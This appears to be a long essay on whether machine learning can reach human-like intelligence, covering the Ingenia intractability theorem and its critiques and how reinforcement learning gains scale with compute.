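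LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* puts a saleable product about five years away. AMI's first partner is Nabla, which makes software for doctors. The best public evidence for LeCun's approach is still V-JEPA 2, from Meta.

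Chollet and Mike Knoop announced their company, Ndea, in January 2025. In The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, the founders compare program synthesis to deep learning in 2012, just before its rapid rise. Y Combinator, a startup investor, lists a team of 15 and describes Ndea's goal as a "factory for rapid scientific advancement". Ndea does not appear to have published a result that would test the founders' comparison.

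## The view that learning human-like intelligence is computationally intractable

Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet all hope that a better learning algorithm will succeed where present ones fall short. The most pessimistic position is that no learning algorithm can succeed, because the computation required will always be infeasible. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they think a machine with human-like intelligence is possible in principle. However, they deny that anyone can feasibly build one by machine learning. Their theorem seems sound, but it is about a much more general problem than learning from people, and it does not support their conclusion.

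### What "intractable" and "NP-hard" mean

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size, n. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and intractable if no method does. The table shows solution times for two rates of growth on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

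| Size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00003 seconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.0002 seconds | 37 years |
| 90 | 0.0007 seconds | 39 billion years |

For many problems, nobody knows whether a fast method exists. Suppose a host is choosing guests from n people and must meet a long list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three things, such as inviting Ann, leaving out Ben, or inviting Carl. This is a form of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Checking a proposed guest list is quick, but there are 2ⁿ possible lists.

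NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also lead to a fast way of breaking RSA encryption. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but no one has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

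### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. A situation is at most n digits long. The examples come from a probability distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up.

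Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that a person might show in situation s, so |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 50 are suitable in any given situation. Picking at random succeeds 5% of the time. If n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n², the program has to be right only 5.0001% of the time. Ingenia needs only a small probability δ(n) of finding such a program, though δ(n) must also shrink no faster than 1 over a fixed power of n.

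The other conditions are just as favorable. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program definitely exists. Real developers have to work with internet text that often lacks its original context. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore argue that the real problem is at least as hard as Ingenia's.

### The proof

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human thought. A computer receives strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit k. It can ask for more examples, and it knows that one of these cases holds:

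- In the perfect case, some fast program no longer than k predicts every label correctly.
- In the chance case, no program that short, fast or slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Its accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5 and the strings are 10,000 bits long, the advantage over a coin is at most about 10⁻³⁰.

The computer has to decide which case it is in. This can be hard even though the cases are so far apart, because the labels that a program produces can look exactly like coin tosses to anyone who does not know the program. Trying every program up to the size limit is as infeasible here as it was for AIXItl.

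The evidence that no shortcut works in general comes from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who proved that learning efficient programs from examples is NP-hard. This settled a question that had been open for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues take from it that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, and then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning could be turned against it:

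1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. There are now two behaviours, one of them right, so picking at random succeeds half the time.
3. Run the learning method many times, because each run may have only a small chance of success. If that chance is 1%, then 500 runs give a 99.3% chance of at least one success.
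4. Test each resulting program on new examples and keep the most accurate one.
5. If that program clearly does better than 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so the learning method will almost certainly produce something better than a coin toss, while in the chance case no such program exists. Every step of the procedure is fast, so the whole would be a fast solution to an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist, and call this result the Ingenia theorem.

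Because the procedure uses random samples, the proof rests on a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that even an algorithm that makes random choices, and is allowed an occasional wrong answer, cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is also unproven, but most computer scientists believe it.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude about AI

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that every existing AI system came from either a fast method, which cannot solve Ingenia's problem, or a slow one that its developers stopped early. They conclude that these systems, which they call "decoys", must all behave unlike people in an enormous number of situations. They consider it astronomically unlikely that anyone will build something like a human mind within the next few decades.

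They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind in parts. If engineers could build every part quickly and join the parts quickly, they could build the whole quickly, which contradicts the theorem.

Proponents of this view do not change their minds when they see impressive AI systems. They point to cases in which a system seemed human-like until researchers tested it more carefully, and they hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Many systems have failed stricter tests, but one would expect such failures from any unfinished technology, so they are weak evidence for a mathematical barrier. And if a system passed every test, one could always reply that the tests had been too easy.

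In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates general intelligence through machine learning. The theorem doesn't estimate time, so this is an illustration, not a calculation. Much of the article is about a different question, whether AI models can explain the mind. Radboud University reports that they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. That may be a good reason for psychologists to be careful with AI models, but a machine can be useful or intelligent without explaining how people think.

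### The gap in the argument

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D in two senses. When they describe Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But their proof has to let D be any distribution from which a computer can quickly generate examples, because step 2 gives Ingenia's learning method the strings and labels of an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem. A method that works well on human behaviour might fail completely on those strings, and then the proof reaches no contradiction.

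The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every such distribution. Guerzhoy accepts this and notes that researchers have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. To extend the result to human-like intelligence, one would have to show that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn.

Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at contain objects with edges, surfaces and parts. A learner can use these regularities.

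Ingenia's problem becomes much easier if the distribution of behaviours has even simple structure. In the earlier example, 5% of all behaviours suit any given situation. Now suppose that saying nothing is suitable in 20% of situations. A program that always says nothing is then right 20% of the time, far above the 5.0001% it needs. It is obviously not intelligent, but it solves the formal problem, and Ingenia can find it by noticing which behaviour is most common. The same method works for any distribution in which some behaviour is noticeably more common than average. The hard distributions in the theorem must therefore lack even this simple regularity, which human behaviour certainly has. A higher standard than "slightly better than chance" would rule out the silent program, but someone would then have to prove that real human behaviour is hard to learn to that standard.

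### Learning to recognise photographs

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning that has already succeeded. The proof uses no facts about people, so its mathematics stays the same if one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but AlexNet learned to do this well in 2012.

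One could object that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations get larger, or that AlexNet may have succeeded at an intractable problem by luck. Guerzhoy therefore gives a simpler example, in which the task is to decide whether the average brightness of a picture is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can easily learn to do this for pictures of any size, yet the argument implies that this task is intractable too. So something must be wrong with the step from the theorem to the claim about a particular task.

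### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a problem, and a particular case may be much easier. Guerzhoy's example is 2-SAT, a restricted form of SAT. In the party problem, this means that each condition offers only two options, such as "invite Ann or leave out Ben." Under that condition, a host who invites Ben must also invite Ann. A computer can follow chains of such consequences quickly, even for thousands of people, so the party problem is easy when every condition has this form. The general problem is still NP-hard.

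The Ingenia theorem does not establish whether human behaviour is an easy or a hard case, and it gives no lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier than the real one in several ways, such as providing perfect data. But they made it harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution, and they did not show that the simplifications outweigh this requirement.

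The learner's inductive bias also matters, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. AlexNet was convolutional, so it applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. This bias suits photographs but would be useless for arbitrary strings. Children learn to act like people from limited experience, so the task is feasible for a learner that starts with the right biases. Engineers may never find those biases, as Guerzhoy acknowledges.

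### Can the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, and the 2026 restatement repeats the theorem without discussing his objection. The closest thing to a defence is their suggestion that the distribution is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate examples from it quickly. Guerzhoy finds this point in their paper and in a social media post by van Rooij.

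The restriction is sensible, since people presumably produce their behaviour by some feasible process, but it still allows much that has nothing to do with people. For example, a computer can quickly apply a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. Pairs of these inputs and outputs satisfy the restriction, and no known method can learn to predict one from the other.

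A more promising way to repair the argument would be to find something that people do and machines cannot learn. People can follow instructions, so one might argue that human behaviour includes the results of nearly any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts this for two reasons. First, human working memory is small, so a person needs pen and paper to carry out a complicated algorithm, and the algorithm may be much easier to learn if the training data include the written steps. Second, people may use only well-known algorithms, and a learner has far less to discover if the training data contain a working program for each one.

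Some human behaviour is impossible to predict. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message, no learner without the key can predict the result. Other people cannot either, so nobody would call a machine unintelligent for failing. A repaired proof would have to show that some behaviour that matters for human-like intelligence is unlearnable.

In his reply, Guerzhoy does not claim that machine learning will produce human-like intelligence, that the problem is tractable, or that the proof can never be repaired. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved that general intelligence is inevitable. Their criticism of the AI industry stands on that point, but the lack of such a proof does not show that the industry will fail.

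### An argument from evolution

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) questions the use of P ≠ NP in this debate. Guerzhoy argues that the Earth is a physical system that produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks that anyone forced to choose should doubt P ≠ NP, as a minority of computer scientists already do, before accepting that such an unlikely event occurred.

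The choice arises only if one accepts that producing such organisms is intractable. It is simpler to hold, as in his earlier reply, that P ≠ NP is true and human intelligence is not one of the hard cases. Evolution also did not learn from samples of human behaviour, the problem that van Rooij and colleagues analysed. The argument is a good reason to doubt that human-like intelligence is impossible to produce, but like the earlier appeal to evolution in "Reward is enough", it does little to show how much computation producing it would take.

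### The three-unit network

An earlier result of this kind came in 1992, when Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training a network of just three units is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. In the theorem, as stated in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026), two hidden units receive the input and one output unit combines their results. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Given a list of inputs with the correct answers, the problem is to decide whether any weights make the network get every answer right.

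Finding the weights is simple for small inputs. Suppose the network should output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. One hidden unit can detect that at least one switch is on, and the other can detect that both are. The output unit then gives 1 if the first detector is active and the second is not. But with thousands of inputs and a set of required outputs that is hard to fit, no known method is guaranteed to find the weights, or show that none exist, in a reasonable time.

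Yet developers routinely train far larger networks, such as DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters. Their problem differs from the one Blum and Rivest analysed because they accept some errors, use many more units than the task strictly needs, and train on data that are not the worst possible. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar reasonably conclude from the theorem only that the existence of good weights does not guarantee that a training method will find them in a feasible amount of time. No one in 1992 could have used the theorem to predict which networks would turn out to be trainable.

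The Ingenia theorem is stronger in one respect, because it covers programs that are wrong most of the time, so tolerating errors does not avoid it. But its proof depends on a limit on program size, because the chance case excludes only programs up to length k. If the learning method could return much longer programs, one of them might succeed even in the chance case, and step 5 would give the wrong answer. Hirahara describes the setting as lying between proper learning, where the answer must have a prescribed form, and improper learning, where any efficient program is allowed. Developers who can use a much larger model than necessary are closer to improper learning. The existence of strong encryption suggests that some distributions would remain unlearnable even in improper learning, so the argument's more serious weakness is its use of an arbitrary distribution.

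### What a valid proof would have to supply

A valid proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, or at least some true facts about it that are sufficient to make learning hard. Without either, no one can mathematically link human behaviour to a problem already known to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues define the form of the data, but nothing in their definition distinguishes people from any other source of strings.

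The proof would also have to specify which learning methods it covers. If a human-like program exists, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then so does a trivial "learning method" that stores the program and prints it out without looking at any data. This method is fast, so no proof can show that every possible method is slow at learning human behaviour. A useful proof would have to cover the methods that people could realistically discover, or include the time needed to discover them.

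The intractability argument would need actual numbers to show that learning is infeasible within a given budget. Intractability describes what happens as n grows without limit, but people deal with situations of limited size. At n = 10,000, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs a number of steps about 3,000 digits long. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps also grows exponentially, but it needs only about 22,000 steps at that size, while a "tractable" method that takes n³ steps needs a trillion.

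Finally, a proof about learning from human examples would leave out much of reinforcement learning. A machine can achieve a wide variety of goals without behaving as people do. For example, a proof that imitating human chess players is intractable would not have applied to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

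## How much reinforcement learning gains from more compute

No proof shows what reinforcement learning can achieve with a given amount of computation, or compute, so the best evidence comes from measuring how much models improve as developers use more of it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. If he is right, companies cannot reach general intelligence through more of the same training alone. But only part of his estimate is based on measurements, and controlled experiments show that the gains depend heavily on the starting model and the details of the method.

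### One bit per rollout

Ord made an earlier argument about information in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of pretraining text. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the limit falls to about 11 bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, because the model can already predict much of the text.

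A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per rollout. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a later version used about 23,000, so the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person more than an hour, Ord guesses that a rollout runs to a million tokens or more, so the reward would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. He thinks the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

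Each token in a rollout also takes more chip time than a token of existing text. Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that a model can process existing text in bulk but has to write a rollout one token at a time. Chips do this inefficiently because they spend much of the time fetching data from memory.

### Why the difficulty has to match the model

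Even one bit per rollout is a best case. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information.

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | about 0.08 bits | about 12 |
| 1 in a million | about 0.00002 bits | about 47,000 |

A model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from another failure. At the lowest success rate in the table, one in a million, a success would provide about 20 bits, but successes are too rare for the model to learn much from them. Showing the model a correct solution provides those 20 bits immediately, which is one reason developers train on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning.

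The same problem returns when a model becomes good at a task. At a 99% success rate, each attempt again provides only 0.08 bits. Ord notes that many practical uses require even higher reliability, so the last stage of training an agent may be particularly wasteful.

Developers can get much more from the same compute by adjusting the difficulty of the training tasks. If a task requires 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. But if a program can check each step, the model can practise the first step until it is reliable, then the first two, and so on, starting each stage with a success rate of about 50%. AlphaZero got a similar benefit from self-play, which matched it against an opponent of its own strength.

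Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) support this with an experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They permanently removed each mathematics problem from training once the model solved it in at least 90% of attempts. The model reached a higher final score than when it trained on all the problems throughout.

### What a bit is worth

Ord acknowledges that his argument sets only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and, like Millidge, he thinks some bits are worth far more than others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how poorly a count of bits predicts the result. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%, though its 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, of information on which answers were correct. At 3 bits per token, its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens had provided about 5.5 terabytes,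 some 8 million times as much.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight finished training runs introduces at most 3 bits of information. That does not limit how much better the chosen run can be, since a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Reinforcement learning can also produce a large improvement from little information if pretraining has already given the model both a good approach and a bad one.

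The information argument also does not explain why progress should slow down. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, each tenfold increase in compute would still bring as much improvement as before. For the returns to be worse, that ratio has to grow during training.

Longer rollouts can have this effect. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training, which may partly explain poor returns.

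### Adding more signal

A developer can give the model more than one bit of information per rollout. If a programming task has ten tests, scoring the model by the number it passes can provide up to 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that partial credit will usually add more than a few useful bits, which would offset little of a 10,000-fold loss.

Rewarding individual steps provides more signal but can take more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the options. Rewards for the final outcome take little compute but give a weak signal, and fixed rules that score progress give feedback more often. A trained model can also grade the intermediate reasoning, but running it uses compute that could have gone to more rollouts.

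Training the critic in PPO also takes compute. Wei and colleagues compared PPO at Scale AI with GRPO, which has no critic. They found that with a small compute budget, the critic saved enough rollouts to justify training it, but with a large budget, GRPO could match PPO with less training compute.

A critic and a larger number of attempts both reduce random noise, so a developer who can run many attempts has less need for a critic. But a critic also makes systematic errors, which more attempts do not remove. On harder tasks, the critic's advantage persisted at higher numbers of attempts. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, PPO with light reliance on its critic still led at 65,536 attempts per update when each attempt lasted 200 actions. The language models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how using a critic compares with running more attempts for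 the largest models.

Another approach is to learn more from failed attempts. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* describes an agent that learns to judge whether an action belongs to a path that leads to a given goal, so it can learn even without human examples or hand-written rewards. Researchers from Princeton and the Warsaw University of Technology found that such agents could benefit from much deeper neural networks than usual, which improved performance by 2 to 50 times depending on the task. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, one with 16 layers walked upright, and one with 256 vaulted over walls.

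In these tests, traditional reinforcement learning methods did not benefit from the extra layers. This suggests that a poor training signal can prevent an agent from using additional compute, and a better one can help. But all the results come from simulations, and the researchers did little testing in unfamiliar situations.

### How Ord reads OpenAI's charts

Developers can use additional compute for inference instead of longer training, mostly by letting the model write more reasoning before it answers. They then pay for that compute every time the model is used.

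When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a pair of graphs showing how AIME accuracy rose with each kind of compute. It left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord judged that both covered a hundredfold increase. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of his essay, reproduces a labelled graph that confirms this. He compared the slopes as follows:

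1. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.
2. With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%, or roughly half as much per tenfold increase.
3. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases instead of two. So 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain as 100 times the inference compute.

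A graph from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, supports the 10,000-fold figure more directly. It shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold across the training of o1 and o3.

Ord then checked the rule against other charts. If 10,000 times the training is worth 100 times the inference, 10 times the training should be worth about 3 times the inference. OpenAI trained o3 with about 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. On a programming test and a science test, o3 likewise needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This fits the rule only if GPT-5 received another 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute, and OpenAI has not said how much it used.

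These comparisons are reasonable, but they come from one company, and the only training curves are for AIME. The o3 model may also differ from o1 in its pretraining, training tasks or algorithm, so its higher scores may not come only from more reinforcement learning.

### From 10,000 to a million

Ord's most striking claim depends on two more assumptions. The first is that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before it. The second is that a model needs about 1,000 times as much inference compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much training compute. He takes the second assumption from a 2021 study by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI.

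A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many, which makes six, or a million times as much compute.

| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 times the inference compute raises AIME accuracy from 20% to 80% | OpenAI's measurements, which Ord read off a chart |
| 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute brings a similar gain | OpenAI's measurements for o1 and o3, which Ord read off charts |
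| Other companies get similar returns | Inference from the similar performance of their models |
| One GPT generation is worth 1,000 times the inference compute | Estimates from earlier research |
| One GPT generation is worth a million times the reinforcement learning compute | Inference from combining the other figures |

Ord calls the result an educated guess, and small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. If 100 times the inference compute were enough to match one GPT generation, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute instead of a million. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, the figure would be about 30,000. Jones's results also may not apply to language models, because he measured the trade-off in programs that play board games.

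### What the next increase would cost

Scaling up reinforcement learning has been a good investment so far because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning for o1 cost 1% as much as pretraining, and a tenfold increase for o3 raised that to 10%. OpenAI got a noticeably better model while the total training cost rose by less than a tenth.

Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing its compute another tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 9.2. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company had already reached this point. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase from there would require replacing every chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size and using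 five years' worth of the world's electricity.

Long before that, companies would find it cheaper to let the model think for longer. Suppose a company spends $100 million on reinforcement learning and $1 billion on running the model before replacing it. Ten times as much training would cost an extra $900 million. Using three times as many tokens per answer would give the same improvement for an extra $2 billion, so more training is cheaper. For the next improvement of the same size, more training would cost another $9 billion, while tripling the tokens would still cost only $2 billion.

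Ord therefore expected 10 or 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would no longer be cheap. Progress would then have to come mainly from using more compute at inference, which makes every use of the model more expensive. His calculation assumes the training method stays about as efficient as it was in 2025.

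### S-shaped curves and ceilings

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns under controlled conditions. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by a single chip. Most of them used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the researchers kept 1,000 for testing. They found that the share of correct answers, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

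R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score the model approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 2,000 GPU-hours. With B = 2, which is close to some of the fitted values, its score rises as follows.

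| GPU-hours | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 40% |
| 4,000 | 52% |
| 8,000 | 58% |
| 16,000 | 59% |
| 100,000 | 60% |

The first 8,000 GPU-hours bring nearly all the improvement, and the next 92,000 add about 2 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its prediction closely matched the results up to 100,000.

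The ceiling depends on how developers train the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer rollouts slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as did using more problems per update. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a company that chooses its method from small experiments without fitting such curves could waste a lot of compute.

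Model size also mattered. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. So pretraining a better model first can improve the result much more efficiently than extending reinforcement learning on a weak one.

These curves are steeper than the line Ord found, but they flatten sooner. With B = 2, a tenfold increase in compute centred on the halfway point takes a model from 9% to 91% of its total possible gain. In OpenAI's charts, a tenfold increase adds only about 15 percentage points, but the gains continue over a 10,000-fold range of compute. OpenAI may have kept raising the ceiling with new tasks, longer rollouts or better methods, though it has not published enough detail to confirm this.

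No amount of extra compute takes a given model past the ceiling, so in that respect it is a more serious obstacle than Ord's estimate suggests. But the outlook is also better than his estimate implies, because a company can raise the ceiling through changes that cost far less than a millionfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so their curves do not show how general the improvement is.

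### Telling a straight line from an S-curve

The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when the compute axis is logarithmic. Ord acknowledges that OpenAI's lines are probably the middle of a larger S-curve. Newer work shows that it is hard to predict where such a line will bend.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 updates. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the results, which were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off as the S-curve predicted. Both fits were less reliable on coding and planning tests.

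They also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas are close approximations over a limited range. A good fit to past results is therefore weak evidence about how much the next hundredfold increase in compute will help. A company could see steady gains over the whole range of compute it has tried and reach the ceiling soon afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and extra inference compute do not always improve the same thing. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem, which is a simple way to use more inference compute. After reinforcement learning, models usually did better on a single attempt but often solved fewer problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, success on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once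 also rose, from 34% to 51%. Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 may therefore hold for some ways of using a model but not others.

### Reinforcement learning from scratch

Reinforcement learning can also improve steadily without pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the agents with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, by comparing their scores on the same game levels.

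Agents' ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent with ten times the compute beats the weaker one on about 80% of levels. Zheng and colleagues used small experiments to predict results at up to 100 times as much compute, and their largest run set a new record in Craftax.

Some of that compute has to go into more experience. In these games, the best network size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.43, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 2.7 times as large and let it play about 3.7 times as long. The extra play is far easier to get in a simulator than in the real world.

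The choice of measure also affects how regular progress looks. Zheng and colleagues could predict the Elo ratings much better than the average game scores, because a game's rewards do not rise smoothly as an agent learns. The overall trend was smooth, but over one stretch in Craftax the best network size fell as compute increased. They link this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

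### Whether gains have slowed since Ord wrote

AI models have continued to improve quickly since late 2025, which is consistent with Ord's prediction. He allowed for one or two further jumps and expected inference to keep raising scores after that. His prediction would be wrong if companies kept getting large gains from reinforcement learning at the same number of tokens per answer, without improving the method or spending far more on training.

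Companies rarely publish the information needed to check this. A new model may have better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, different training tasks and longer answers all at once, so a higher score can't be attributed to any one of them. One of the few relevant reports is from Meta. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta found that the training scores of its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps.

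That fits Ord's view that each further gain of the same size takes a constant multiple of the previous effort. It does not confirm his estimate of how much compute each gain takes, because Meta counted training steps rather than compute, and scores on training tasks may rise faster than scores on new ones. The public evidence supports diminishing returns for a fixed method, but it cannot show whether companies are close to the point where further gains cost too much.

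### The measurement that would settle the matter

Research lacks a measurement of how pretraining and reinforcement learning substitute for each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) observes that studies of pretraining usually ignore what happens afterwards, while studies of reinforcement learning take the starting model as given. It studies both together using chess models that first learn from records of human play and then improve through reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining kept increasing the chance that a model would find a correct answer at least once in many attempts.

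A decisive version would do the same for language models across a wide range of tasks. Researchers could pretrain models with four compute budgets, each ten times the last, and then give copies of each model several amounts of reinforcement learning, also ten times apart. They would need to add training tasks as compute grows, so that a shortage of tasks is not mistaken for a limit of the method. They would then test every model on unfamiliar tasks with the same number of tokens per answer.

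The key result would be how much more reinforcement learning a model needs to make up for getting only a tenth of the pretraining. Ord's estimate implies about 1,000 times as much. If the answer were closer to 10 times, reinforcement learning could replace pretraining as a source of broad improvement for some time. If the weaker model never caught up, the ceiling would be the limit, and companies would have to raise it some other way.

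## How much more data machines need than people, and whether it matters

Extra compute is useful only if there is experience to learn from, and machines use far more experience than people do. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that they may hardly have become better at learning from each example. For language, published figures suggest that machines use very roughly 100,000 times as much data as people. Some common comparisons overstate the gap, but larger models alone would not close it, and the best new training methods have so far closed only a small part of it.

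### Counting the words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

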